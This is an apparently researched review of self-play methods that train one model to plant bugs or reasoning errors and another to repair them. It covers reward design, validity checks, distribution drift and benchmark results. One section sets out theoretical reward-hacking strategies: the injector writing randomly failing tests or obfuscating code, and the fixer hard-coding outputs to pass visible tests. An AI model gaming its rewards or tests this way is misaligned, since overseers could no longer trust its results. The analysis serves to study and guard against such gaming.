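Juneja and colleagues tested whether larger models help by training the injector and critic with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B in all four combinations. Replacing both 8B models with 13B ones raised the average accuracy of the guided solvers by about 3.8 points. A larger injector helped more than a larger critic, which the researchers attribute to the larger injector's wider range of errors.

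The two models differ in more than size. Llama 2 is a generation older than Llama 3.1, and its 13B version is generally worse at mathematics than the newer 8B model. The gain might therefore come from mixing model families or from differences in writing style, and the experiment can't separate these from the effect of size. The pair of 13B models did best in APRM, which does not fit easily with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training worked poorly when the critic was as large as the prover. But APRM's injector changes one step of a human solution without having to solve the problem, so equal size may matter less.

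### Theorems used outside their conditions

The critic's main recurring failure was to accept steps that apply a theorem without checking that it applies. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B had to decide whether this series converges:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt{n}\rfloor}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor$ is the square root of $n$ rounded down. The solver used the alternating series test, and the critic accepted the step. The test requires the signs to switch at every term, but in this series they switch in blocks. Terms 1 to 3 are negative, terms 4 to 8 are positive, and terms 9 to 15 are negative.

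Errors of this kind are hard to label, even for the people who study them. Juneja and colleagues correctly point out that the signs do not alternate, but their claim that the series converges conditionally is also wrong. The first three blocks of same-sign terms add up to about 2.28, 2.09 and 2.04 in absolute value, and later blocks approach 2. The running total therefore keeps rising and falling by about 2, so the series diverges.

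In the other example, the solver had to decide whether $f(a)+f(b)+f(c)$ is always at most 3/2 when $f(x)=x/(1+x^2)$ and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive numbers that add up to 3. The solver concluded that it is by applying Jensen's inequality, which requires $f$ to be concave, or curved downwards, over the whole range of possible values. But $f$ is concave only up to $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, and one of the three numbers can be close to 3. The conclusion is still true, because $f(x)$ never exceeds 1/2. APRM's critic accepted this solution, as a check on the final answer would.

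The critic did flag a different mistake that didn't change the answer. A solver evaluated $(x^5-1)/(x-1)$ at $x=1$ by cancelling $x-1$, which divides by zero, and got the expected answer of 5. The ReST-MCTS critic accepted the step. Juneja and colleagues also credit their critic with catching a missing conversion from centimetres to metres in a chemistry problem, but the step they print gives a pressure of 26.9 pascals for a height of 0.28 cm, which is the correct value after conversion.

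Juneja and colleagues suspect that the injector seldom plants errors about theorem conditions, perhaps because an 8B model is too small to do it well. The validity check could also be the cause. A program can detect division by zero fairly easily, but deciding whether a theorem applies often requires a proof. If the check misses such an error, the injector loses 1 for planting it and learns to avoid the whole category, and a larger injector would learn to do the same. Juneja and colleagues list the designs of both the check and the injector as things to improve.

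## Self-play SWE-RL: planting and repairing bugs in whole repositories

A program can run software and check which tests fail, but it can seldom decide whether a theorem applies. Self-play SWE-RL relies on test results to play the game in entire software repositories, where a bug may span several files. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released it in December 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. A single 32-billion-parameter language model plays both the injector and the fixer. In each role it works as an agent, running commands, reading the output and editing files over many turns. It works inside a *container*, a packaged copy of a repository with all the software it needs to run.

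### How the injector builds a bug

The injector first explores the repository to find the tests and a way to run them. The system picks one of two prompts at random. Under the first, the injector deletes whole files or blocks of code. Under the second, it searches the repository's history for past bug fixes and improvements and undoes some of them. Both prompts also require it to repair trivial damage, such as broken imports, so that the program still runs and the remaining bug is semantic rather than syntactic.

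The injector then submits five files.

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Bug patch | changes the code so that some tests fail |
| Test script | runs the tests that the injector has selected |
| List of test files | names the files that the system will restore before grading |
| Test parser | converts the script's output into "passed" or "failed" for each test |
| Test-weakening patch | deletes or loosens tests that would reveal the bug |

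Suppose the baker's shop runs on a small program. One file, `stock.py`, rejects any order for more rolls than the shop has. Another, `bags.py`, adds a bag when an odd roll is left over. The injector deletes both rules. A test that orders 100 rolls from a stock of 96 and expects a rejection now fails, and so does a test that packs 27 rolls and expects 14 bags. The weakening patch deletes these two tests. Every remaining test passes, so the program appears to work.

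Wei and colleagues weaken the tests for two reasons. Real bugs often survive because no test covers them, and removing tests recreates that gap. The deleted tests also describe exactly what the code should do, so the system can later show them to the fixer in place of a bug report. Wei and colleagues prompt the injector not to leave hints, such as a comment that mentions the bug or commented-out copies of the old tests.

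### The consistency checks

Before the fixer sees a bug, the system runs the five files through a validity check with seven parts:

1. Every listed test file exists in the original repository, and the list includes every file that the weakening patch touches.
2. The parser reliably turns the test output into a result for each test.
3. On the untouched code, the script reports at least a set number of passing tests.
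4. The bug patch changes at least a set number of code files.
5. After the bug patch, at least a set number of the passing tests fail.
6. After the weakening patch, some of the failing tests pass.
7. Every file in the bug patch contributes to the bug.

Wei and colleagues call the last part *inverse mutation testing*. Unlike ordinary mutation testing, which starts from sound code, it starts from the damaged code, restores one file at a time and runs the original tests. In the shop's program, restoring `stock.py` alone makes the test for oversized orders pass, and restoring `bags.py` alone makes the test for 27 rolls pass, so both files count. If the injector had also reworded a greeting in `menu.py` that no test checks, restoring that file would not make any failing test pass, and the system would reject the whole bug. This prevents an injector from reaching the required number of files by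 adding irrelevant edits.

The same rule excludes some real bugs. Suppose the injector deletes a discount function from one file and the line that calls it from another, and every test of discounts needs both. Restoring either file alone fixes none of those tests, so neither file passes the check, although both are part of the bug. Because restoring each file alone must fix at least one test, the rule favours bugs that consist of a separate fault in each file over bugs whose changes depend on one another, which are often harder to repair.

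### What the fixer sees

The fixer starts in the damaged repository with the weakened tests in place. It receives a standard message saying that somebody is improving the test suite and that the code does not yet pass the new tests, and asking it to fix the code. The reversed weakening patch follows the message, so in the shop's program the fixer sees the two tests that the injector deleted. They show how the program should behave on those inputs, but the fixer has to find the missing rules itself.

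Software repositories normally include their full version history, which git stores in a hidden directory. A fixer could find the original code there and copy it back, so the system deletes the directory and starts a new history whose first entry is the damaged code. The injector works before this step and can use the full history.

To grade a repair, the system rebuilds the damaged repository from the original, applies the fixer's changes and restores all the listed test files, so the fixer can't win by editing them. Then it runs the injector's script. The fixer earns +1 if every test passes, both those the bug broke and those that passed all along, and −1 otherwise.

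The fixer can still read the tests that decide its reward. In the shop's program, it could write code that returns 14 bags for 27 rolls and leaves every other odd number wrong. Wei and colleagues saw no such behaviour, but they list the risk as a limitation and suggest hiding some of the tests in future versions.

Wei and colleagues first tried having the model write ordinary bug reports, but the reports copied the tests, contradicted themselves and converged on the same few patterns. They attribute this to the model's limited skill with language and a reward that did not encourage quality or variety. The final system uses no bug reports, so any gain on benchmarks that state each problem in plain language has to carry over from a different kind of task.

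### Bugs from failed repairs

Deleting code produces bugs that are easy to validate, but it gives the fixer a narrow task, which is mostly to rewrite the missing part. Programmers' bugs come much more often from code that almost works than from deleted code. Wei and colleagues therefore turn some of the fixer's failed attempts into new tasks, which they call *higher-order bugs*.

Suppose the fixer restores the rule against oversized orders but writes "at least as large as the stock" instead of "larger than the stock". The shop now refuses a customer who wants all 96 rolls, and an existing test for that case fails. The system keeps the repository in this state and gives it to the fixer as a new task. BugLab planted wrong comparisons like this one on purpose, but here the bug came from a model trying to write correct code. The system needs no new proof that a bug exists, because a repair counts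 as failed only if a test still fails.

The system stops after one such generation because Wei and colleagues expect later generations to repeat existing bugs. Higher-order bugs should also help with tasks that are too hard at first, because a failed attempt may have completed part of the repair. The paper doesn't test the system without them, so how much they contribute to the overall gain is unknown.

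### The solve-rate reward and its optimum

The injector's reward depends on the solve rate, $s$, and on a penalty $\alpha$, which Wei and colleagues set to 0.8.

| What happens to the bug | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| It fails the checks | $-1$ |
| The fixer repairs it in every attempt or in none | $-\alpha$ |
| The fixer repairs it in some attempts only | $1-(1+\alpha)s$ |

Wei and colleagues adapted this reward from Absolute Zero, an earlier system in which one model sets and solves its own coding problems. The injector receives −0.8 for a bug that the fixer always repairs or never repairs. For other bugs, the reward rises with difficulty. With eight attempts, a bug repaired once earns 0.775 and a bug repaired seven times earns −0.575. The −0.8 penalty is slightly smaller than the penalty for an invalid bug, so the injector still gains by learning to pass the checks.

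The reward seems to favour bugs that the fixer almost never solves, but an injector that aims for those will often get $s=0$. To find the best target, suppose that each of $n$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$. The average of $s$ is then $p$. The formula in the last row also gives the right value at $s=1$, where it equals $-\alpha$. It is wrong only at $s=0$, where it gives 1 and the injector receives $-\alpha$. That outcome has probability $(1-p)^n$ and costs $1+\alpha$ more than the formula allows for, so the expected reward for a valid bug is

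$$R(p) = 1-(1+\alpha)\big[\,p+(1-p)^n\,\big].$$

The injector does best when the bracket is smallest. Its slope is $1-n(1-p)^{n-1}$, and setting this to zero gives

$$p^* = 1-n^{-1/(n-1)}.$$

The best solve probability for the injector is about 0.37 with $n=4$ attempts, 0.26 with $n=8$, the usual number in Self-play SWE-RL, and 0.17 with $n=16$. It falls because with more attempts the injector can plant harder bugs and still expect at least one repair. The penalty $\alpha$ affects how much the injector can lose, but not how hard its bugs should be.

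The table gives some values for eight attempts and $\alpha=0.8$.

| True solve probability | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Injector's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.125 | 34% | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.35 | 3% | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | almost 0 | −0.35 |

In the paper's appendix, Wei and colleagues set up the same expected value, plot it for eight attempts and put the optimum at around 0.2. The exact optimum is a little higher, but aiming at 0.2 lowers the injector's expected reward by only 0.03. They also compare their reward with a smoother one, $s^a(1-s)^b$, which peaks near $a/(a+b)$. Averaged over eight attempts, the two curves look much alike. Their reward's sudden drop at $s=0$ disappears because no injector can control whether a hard bug gets zero repairs or one.

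This flat peak makes the reward a weak training signal. The expected reward stays within 0.06 of its maximum for solve probabilities between 0.2 and 0.35, while the reward for a single bug has a standard deviation of about 0.44 at the optimum. An injector would need to plant a great many bugs to determine which of two similar difficulties has the higher expected reward.

Wei and colleagues tested how much the solve rate contributes by replacing the injector's reward with a simpler one, +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid bug. The trained models did almost as well, and Wei and colleagues call the full reward's advantage largely negligible. They attribute the small difference partly to noise and partly to the injector having to learn from a single number the many things that make a bug hard. Even with the simple reward, the bugs change during training because the injector shares its weights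 with a fixer that keeps improving.

Other evidence suggests that an injector can plant bugs far from the ideal difficulty. *SWE-growth* (2026) studied 63 valid bugs planted in real repositories, with four repair attempts at each. If every bug had been at the ideal difficulty for four attempts, about 82% would have had both successes and failures. Only 13 of the 63 did. The fixer never repaired 47 and always repaired 3. That study used its own injector and fixer, so it doesn't measure how well Wei and colleagues' injector found its target, but it shows how often a valid bug can be useless for training.

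### How an injector could win without teaching anything

While the fixer does best by repairing every bug, the injector does best by holding the solve rate near 0.26, and it may be able to do that in ways that teach the fixer nothing. The appendix describes several theoretical strategies of this kind, but Wei and colleagues do not report that their model found any.

The simplest exploit is a test that fails at random. If a test passes with probability 0.26 whatever the code does, the injector gets its best expected reward on every bug, and the fixer's reward depends only on chance. Requiring tests to give the same result each time doesn't prevent this, because the injector can write a test that computes a number from the text of the code and passes or fails according to that number. The result is then fixed for any one repair but differs unpredictably between repairs. Requiring the original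 code to pass doesn't help either, because the injector can add an exception for the original text.

Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files before grading, which blocks the simplest version of this. But the injector writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, so it still controls part of the grading. It could also put the random failure in the program instead of the tests, then scramble the whole codebase so that no fixer could find the change. Wei and colleagues think such strategies are hard to rule out in principle as long as the injector can write arbitrary code.

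A second kind of strategy needs no such tricks. The injector picks one narrow source of difficulty and adjusts it as the fixer improves. It could hide the same type of bug under increasingly confusing code, or combine several bugs of medium difficulty into one task that counts as solved only if the fixer repairs them all. If the fixer repairs each bug with probability 0.8, it solves a six-bug task with probability 0.26. When the fixer improves to 0.9, the injector can use thirteen bugs to bring the solve probability back to 0.25. The injector's reward stays near the maximum, while the fixer keeps practising the same few repairs. Wei and colleagues call this the "tunnel-vision" challenger.

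These strategies undermine the comparison in the paper's introduction to AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by self-play from the rules alone. In those games, more play makes both sides better at the thing people care about. Wei and colleagues conclude in the appendix that the bug game is different, and that training should stop well before the injector has fully exploited the rules. They recommend a large and varied stock of real code, and an injector that stays close to the strategy in its prompt. The injector can learn to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty, but not much more. That advice fits poorly with a title about superintelligent agents, since variety would come mainly from the prompt and the supply of human code rather than from the competition.

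### Results on SWE-bench

The base model was CWM-sft, a version of Meta's Code World Model from before its reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues trained it for 150 updates, about 2.5 billion tokens, on 512 GPUs. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked, and on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 longer and more complex problems. The model made one attempt at each problem.

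Self-play raised the share of solved problems by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of such a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so the 10.4-point gain is too large to be chance. Each problem comes with a written description of the fault, so the gains measure skill at repairing faults, not at detecting them.

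OpenAI reported in 2026 that both benchmarks contain faulty tests. It audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The model was graded on the same tests before and after training, so the faults don't obviously favour self-play, but they make the exact size of the gain less certain.

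Wei and colleagues also trained the base model by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same repositories, using issue descriptions and test suites that people had written or selected. Self-play scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. The paper shows the comparison only as curves, so the size of the lead is less clear than the ranking. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's own tasks provide a richer signal than human-engineered ones. However, the baseline used the same training settings as self-play, and those settings may not have been the best for it.

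### Why plain prompting produced one-line bugs

In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues compared three ways of asking for bugs and scored the results on the 1,231 problems in the two benchmarks combined. The first prompt asked the injector to introduce bugs without saying how. The second told it to remove substantial pieces of code. The third was the full system, which randomly chooses between removing code and undoing past changes.

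All three improved the model, and the plain prompt improved it least. With that prompt, the injector's bugs became superficial one-line edits, such as changing a variable's starting value from 0 to 1. The large model was free to write any bug, but BugLab's injector could already make this edit from its fixed list. Removing code worked better because the fixer had to understand a repository well enough to rebuild what was missing, and adding the history prompt worked best.

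The injector loses 0.8 for each bug that the fixer always repairs, so the reward should have discouraged easy one-line edits. It did not, which further suggests that the prompt shaped the bugs more than the reward did. The history prompt probably also kept the bugs closer to real ones, since it restores faults that developers once had to fix. The reward does not favour realism, and Choi and colleagues later studied how far planted bugs drift from real ones without such help.

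Wei and colleagues also trained each role without the other. A model that only planted bugs became worse at solving the benchmark problems. A model that only repaired bugs, drawn from a deduplicated set of valid and solvable ones from early self-play, improved less than one that did both. They attribute the difference to the steady supply of new bugs in self-play, but the repair-only model also had no practice planting bugs, so the experiment can't show which of the two was the cause.

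Training on only the 23 repositories that the benchmarks draw on did no better than training on a larger and more varied set from elsewhere. Wei and colleagues, who used versions of the code older than any test problem, suspect that 23 repositories offer too little variety. Longer training was impossible because the model eventually began to produce gibberish. They list the training settings, the length of the tasks and self-play itself among the possible causes.

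### Smaller gains in other groups' runs

Two later projects ran Self-play SWE-RL as a baseline. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model and three rounds of 12,000 validated tasks each. Its own injector targets weaknesses that another model has found in records of the fixer's past attempts. *SWE-growth* began with 101 real issues and a 30-billion-parameter model. The table gives the gain in points from Self-play SWE-RL in each project.

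| Run by | Base model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | CWM-sft, 32B | +10.4 | +7.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | +4.4 (42.6 to 47.0) | |
| *SWE-growth* | Qwen3-Coder-30B | | +1.4 (27.7 to 29.1) |

The gain in the last row is about as large as the 1.3-point spread between evaluation runs. Half a point of it came from a warm-up before self-play, in which the model learned from a stronger model's repairs. Both projects had a reason to want a baseline they could beat, and neither trained on close to 512 GPUs, so the low figures may reflect scale and tuning more than the method. In both runs the competing method started from the same model and finished ahead, by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified for Xiao and colleagues and by 2.6 on SWE-Bench Pro in *SWE-growth*. The gain of ten points therefore rests on one group's experiment, with one base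 model from the company where most of that group works.

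## Anchored Self-Play: when planted bugs drift away from real ones

Wei and colleagues kept their injector close to real code by telling it to remove existing code or undo past changes. Choi and colleagues let theirs make any edit, then tested the fixer on bugs from other sources. The fixer improved on those bugs at first and then got worse, even as it kept improving on the injector's own. Choi and colleagues attribute this to *distribution drift*, in which the injector's errors become less like those that occur in real work. Unit tests can show that an edit breaks a program, but not that a programmer or a coding model would ever make that edit.

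### The game and its difficulty reward

The tasks come from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems that rely heavily on libraries. For each task, the injector writes four faulty versions of the correct solution. It is told to add one or a few subtle bugs without drastic rewriting, but its prompt does not limit the kinds of edit. The fixer makes four attempts at each valid bug and must write out the whole corrected program each time.

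As in Self-play SWE-RL, the injector's reward depends on the solve rate.

| What happens to the bug | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| It fails the validity check | −1 |
| The fixer repairs it in every attempt or in none | −0.2 |
| The solve rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75 | +1 |

With four attempts, every bug that the fixer repairs sometimes but not always falls into the last row. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected reward for a valid bug is

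$$1.2\,\big[1-p^4-(1-p)^4\big]-0.2.$$

This reward peaks at 0.85 when $p$ is one half, and it is still 0.62 when $p$ is 0.25 or 0.75. With four attempts, the reward of Wei and colleagues peaks when $p$ is 0.37, so this game favours slightly easier bugs. The formula does not depend on what the bug looks like, so a bizarre edit earns as much as a common mistake of the same difficulty.

### BugSourceBench

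Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench to measure the effect of a bug's origin. It keeps the tasks, specifications and tests fixed and changes only the faulty program. The table shows the *fix rate*, the share of bugs that a model repairs in one attempt, for two models on bugs from four sources. Both models saw the output of the failing tests.

| Source | How the bug arose | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | GPT-5.2 |
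|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Annotators made one to four small edits to the correct solution | 58.3 | 67.7 |
| Human-edited | GPT-5-mini wrote a wrong solution, and annotators edited it but kept it wrong | 30.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to solve the task and failed | 7.1 | 44.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b tried to solve the task and failed | 7.0 | 50.4 |

One task is to write a program that adds up each row of a table of numbers, runs a one-component statistical analysis on the sums, and charts the share of the variance that the component explains. The human bug sets the number of components to ten instead of one. The human-edited program charts the amount of variance explained instead of the share. Both models' programs add up the columns instead of the rows.

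The human bugs are also planted, by annotators instructed to imitate developers' mistakes such as off-by-one errors and misused library functions. The two models' errors come from failed attempts to write correct code, so they are closer to errors that occur in ordinary work. The Qwen-7B errors come from the model that Choi and colleagues went on to train, so their fixer starts out repairing its own mistakes.

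The benchmark keeps only tasks that have a bug from every source, so GPT-5-mini, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b must each have failed a task at least once in up to 16 tries for it to be included. This removes the easiest tasks. The main test set has 127 tasks with 508 bugs in total, and a separate set of 81 tasks is used to choose which version of the model to keep from each training run.

### Fix rates that rise and then fall

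Choi and colleagues first tested each player against a frozen opponent, and both improved as intended. A frozen fixer repaired fewer bugs from later versions of the injector, and later versions of the fixer repaired more bugs from a frozen injector. But on BugSourceBench, the fix rate rose early in training and then fell, with the largest drop on the human and human-edited bugs.

Choi and colleagues state in one abstract that self-play degrades repair of human-authored bugs, but the final scores are no lower than the untrained model's. "Fixer only" in the table means training against a frozen injector, with some reference bugs from the benchmark's four sources mixed in.

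| Source of the bugs | Untrained | Fixer only | Self-play | Anchored Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

Self-play beat the untrained model on all four sources, including by 5.4 points on human bugs. Performance therefore peaks during training and then falls, and choosing the version that does best on the 81 validation tasks avoids much of the drop. But stopping early limits how long self-play can continue, when its main attraction is an endless supply of new training data. Developers also need a sample of realistic bugs to know when to stop.

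Choi and colleagues say in their text that the untrained model fixes 30.8% of human bugs, but that is its rate on human-edited bugs. If 30.8% were right for both sources, the mean would be 18.9, not 25.8.

Another experiment suggests the damage may be more serious. To test whether drift occurs because the two players share one set of weights, Choi and colleagues also trained them with separate weights. This did not help, as self-play's mean fix rate was 20.9% with shared weights and 19.6% with separate ones. They conclude that the reward causes the drift. But the same shared-weight method had a mean fix rate of 29.1% in the main results, and its fix rate on human bugs was 63.7% there and only 31.7% here.

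The paper does not explain the gap. These scores may come from the end of training rather than from the best version of the model. Anchored Self-Play scored almost the same in both places (35.5% and 36.1%), as expected if its performance doesn't decline during training. If this guess is right, full-length self-play made the model lose almost half of its original skill at repairing human bugs.

### Mixing in reference bugs and rewarding similarity

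Anchored Self-Play adds a pool of 900 reference bugs for the training tasks, with equal numbers from the four sources. The pool affects both players.

The system sometimes gives the fixer a reference bug for the same task instead of the planted one. Only the fixer learns from these games, because the injector did not write the bug. When Choi and colleagues also trained the injector on these games, the mean fix rate dropped from 36.1% to 33.6%.

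For the injector, the system rewards edits that resemble the reference edits. An embedding model encodes the difference between the correct program and the faulty one. The similarity score, $\text{sim}(b)$, is the average closeness of bug $b$ to its five nearest reference edits, on a scale from 0 to 1. A valid bug then earns

$$r(b) = r_{\text{base}}(b) + 0.2\,\operatorname{clip}\big(\text{sim}(b) - B_t\big),$$

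where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the difficulty reward, $B_t$ is a running average of recent similarity scores, and "clip" cuts off extreme values. If recent bugs averaged 0.60, a bug that scores 0.75 earns an extra 0.03 and one that scores 0.45 loses 0.03. That is tiny next to the gap of 1.2 between a bug of suitable difficulty and one that is too easy or too hard.

The similarity term can matter more than its factor of 0.2 suggests, because GRPO compares the four bugs for a task and divides by the spread of their rewards. If all four earn +1 for difficulty, only similarity separates them. Similarity scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 then give weights of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and a factor of 2 would give the same weights unless clipping interferes. Without the similarity term, all four weights would be zero and the injector would learn nothing from that task. If every bug had the ideal solve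 probability of one half, all four would earn +1 in about 59% of tasks. The similarity reward therefore has the most influence on an injector that has already learned to judge difficulty.

Choi and colleagues subtract the running average because they found it more stable than using the raw score. In GRPO, however, subtracting the same number from all four rewards has no effect, so the running average can matter only if clipping changes a score or if some of the four bugs are invalid, since invalid bugs get no similarity term.

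### The size of the gain

Each remedy did little by itself. Self-play alone repaired 29.1% of the 508 bugs. Adding reference bugs raised this to 29.5% (about 2 more repairs), adding the similarity reward raised it to 30.9% (about 9 more), and adding both raised it to 36.1% (about 36 more). Choi and colleagues argue that the remedies complement each other, because one steers the injector towards realistic bugs while the other keeps the fixer practising on them. That is plausible, but the gains from the single remedies are too small to distinguish from chance.

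Most of the improvement came on the two models' errors, where the fix rate rose from 8.7% to 21.3% and from 12.6% to 21.3%. On the 127 human bugs, where the drift was supposed to do the most harm, it rose by 1.3 points, which means Anchored Self-Play repaired 82 or 83 bugs and self-play repaired 81. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, an abstract of the same work, Choi, Kaya and colleagues claim a gain of 3.4 points on human-authored bugs, but that figure averages the human and human-edited sources.

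The mix of bugs in the pool affects what the fixer learns. The table uses means recalculated from the four scores, because the published means for the human-only and model-only pools are swapped.

| Reference pool | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play) | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Human only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
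| Model only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| All four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Human references barely helped with the models' errors, so planting bugs that resemble one kind does not guarantee skill at repairing another. The full pool comes from the same four sources as the test, so part of the gain in the main result may come from practising on the kinds of bug that the benchmark contains. The model-only pool did worse on model errors than the full pool, which is hard to explain except by chance or a difference in pool size.

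Anchoring reintroduces some human work, since half of the pool came from annotators. It is unclear how much of that work is necessary. The fixer improved with as few as 50 references, although larger pools helped more. If the model-only pool contains no human-edited bugs, as its name suggests, developers can get 5.3 of the 7 points without annotators by collecting models' failed attempts at tasks that already have tests.

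Self-play with the injector limited to a set of small code mutations, as in BugLab, had a mean fix rate of 23.4%, lower than the untrained model's. Restricting the edits was therefore not enough to make the bugs useful. Fix rates for wrong values, such as an incorrect constant or variable name, stayed at 36% or 37% under every method. Anchored Self-Play raised the fix rate for misused library functions from 20% to 29%.

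The researchers also ran two tests outside BugSourceBench, their own benchmark. On 1,340 faulty programs from DebugBench, the untrained model repaired 55.0%, self-play 58.7% and Anchored Self-Play 60.3%. Ordinary self-play still helped, and anchoring added less than it had on BugSourceBench. In the other test, the 7-billion-parameter fixers tried to repair solutions by the larger DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which passed 29.5% of tasks alone. After two rounds of repair, the pass rate was 37.8% with the self-play fixer and 43.3% with the anchored one.

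### Suspiciously similar results on a second model

Choi and colleagues repeated the main experiment with another base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct. The table shows how much each model's fix rate changed from that of its untrained version, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Base model | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixer only | Qwen | 0.0 | −0.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
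| Fixer only | DeepSeek | 0.0 | −0.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| Self-play | Qwen | +5.4 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| Self-play | DeepSeek | −0.8 | −0.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| Anchored Self-Play | Qwen | +6.7 | +6.2 | +14.2 | +14.3 |
| Anchored Self-Play | DeepSeek | +6.7 | +6.2 | +14.2 | +14.3 |

Ten of the twelve changes are the same for both models to a tenth of a point. Even if the methods worked equally well on both, separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, because one extra repair moves a score by 0.8 points. Several of the DeepSeek scores, such as 3.7% and 2.6%, also don't correspond to any whole number of repairs out of 127. The researchers do not comment on the match. An error in preparing the table seems likely, and until someone explains the match, the DeepSeek results can't count as independent confirmation.

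This weakens the evidence for drift as well as for the remedy. The two changes that differ between the models are in self-play's scores on human and human-edited bugs, where DeepSeek ended 0.8 points, or about one task, below its untrained version. These are the only scores in either main comparison where self-play did worse than no training.

### Other ways to stay close to real bugs

Researchers noticed the gap between planted and real bugs before LLMs were used to plant them. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) tested a critic that was nearly perfect at finding randomly planted variable errors. On real errors, the share it caught fell by 56 points. When the researchers also added the large amount of sound code that surrounds real bugs, only 3% of its warnings were right. A critic trained on BugLab's bugs had a similar drop. To fix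 this, they trained first on planted bugs and then on a few hundred real ones among about a hundred thousand sound functions. Anchored Self-Play addresses only the difference in the bugs themselves. Its fixer always receives broken code, so it never has to deal with real bugs being rare, which causes much of a critic's poor performance on real code.

Reversing real repairs, as in Break-It-Fix-It, gives the injector realistic examples from the start. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an injector on 13,407 real fixes in reverse, and *SWE-growth* also prepares its injector with bugs built from resolved issues before self-play begins. In *SWE-at-Scale*, three experienced engineers compared planted bugs with real ones and chose which they would be more likely to meet in practice. They chose the planted bug in 55.9% of cases, and in 61.2% when the injector first described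 the bug in words. This is a more independent test of realism than that of Choi and colleagues, who showed that anchored bugs were closer to real ones by the same kind of similarity score that the training rewarded. But real bugs are realistic by definition, so a rate above 50% shows that engineers' sense of what is typical is imperfect too.

A model can make bugs by accident, without having to imitate real ones. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that a coding agent planted on request with bugs that it caused while trying to do something else. The planted bugs were less varied and far simpler than real ones. Selecting bugs after they are generated may also help. *RXSynth* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, a smaller set of synthetic bugs chosen for closeness to real ones could train a better model than a larger unfiltered set.

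Resemblance to real bugs is still only an indirect measure of how useful a planted bug is for training. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates training value directly, though in games where one model sets problems for another instead of planting bugs. The problem-setter gets a higher reward when training on its problem would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. With 32 reference problems from MATH, the solver scored 1.5 points higher on coding tests and 2.7 higher on mathematics than when the problem-setter was rewarded for difficulty alone. The method takes more computation, and with equal GPU time the lead was about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

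Anchoring can lead the problem-setter to copy its references. In a version for theorem proving, the problem-setter could see the reference theorem, and by round 75, 96% of the problems eligible for a reward were near copies of it. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought copying below 0.5%. In Anchored Self-Play, the injector's prompt contains only the task and its correct solution, so it can't copy a reference bug directly.

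## How the systems confirm that a planted error is real

Anchoring makes planted errors more like real ones, but it depends on each planted change being an error. The validity check can pass a harmless change as an error or discard a valid error. When it discards a valid error, the game loses a training example, and most of the games also penalize the injector.

### What each check needs and where it fails

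Earlier sections describe every check in the table except the majority vote, which comes from *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In R-Zero, one model writes mathematics questions, another answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. R-Zero plants no errors, but the table includes the vote because it needs no material from people, which makes it tempting where the other checks are unavailable.

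| Check | Used by | What it needs | Harmless changes it passes as errors | Real errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewrite | Allamanis and colleagues | a list of rewrites | rewrites that leave the behaviour unchanged | all kinds outside the list, which it can't plant |
| Known final answer | Kirchner and colleagues | an answer key | right answers that the key has wrong or writes differently | wrong steps that still reach the right answer |
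| Repeated completions | Chen and colleagues | an answer key and a solver that usually succeeds | true steps that confuse the solver | errors from which the solver recovers |
| Comparison with a reference solution | Juneja and colleagues | a worked solution to every problem | correct steps that take another route | errors that a program can't test, such as many misused theorems |
| Unit tests | Wei and colleagues, Choi and colleagues | a program that runs, with tests | changes to details that a test fixes but nobody requires | faults that no test covers |
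| The model's own majority vote | Huang and colleagues | only the model | sound work that the model usually misjudges | errors that the model usually overlooks |

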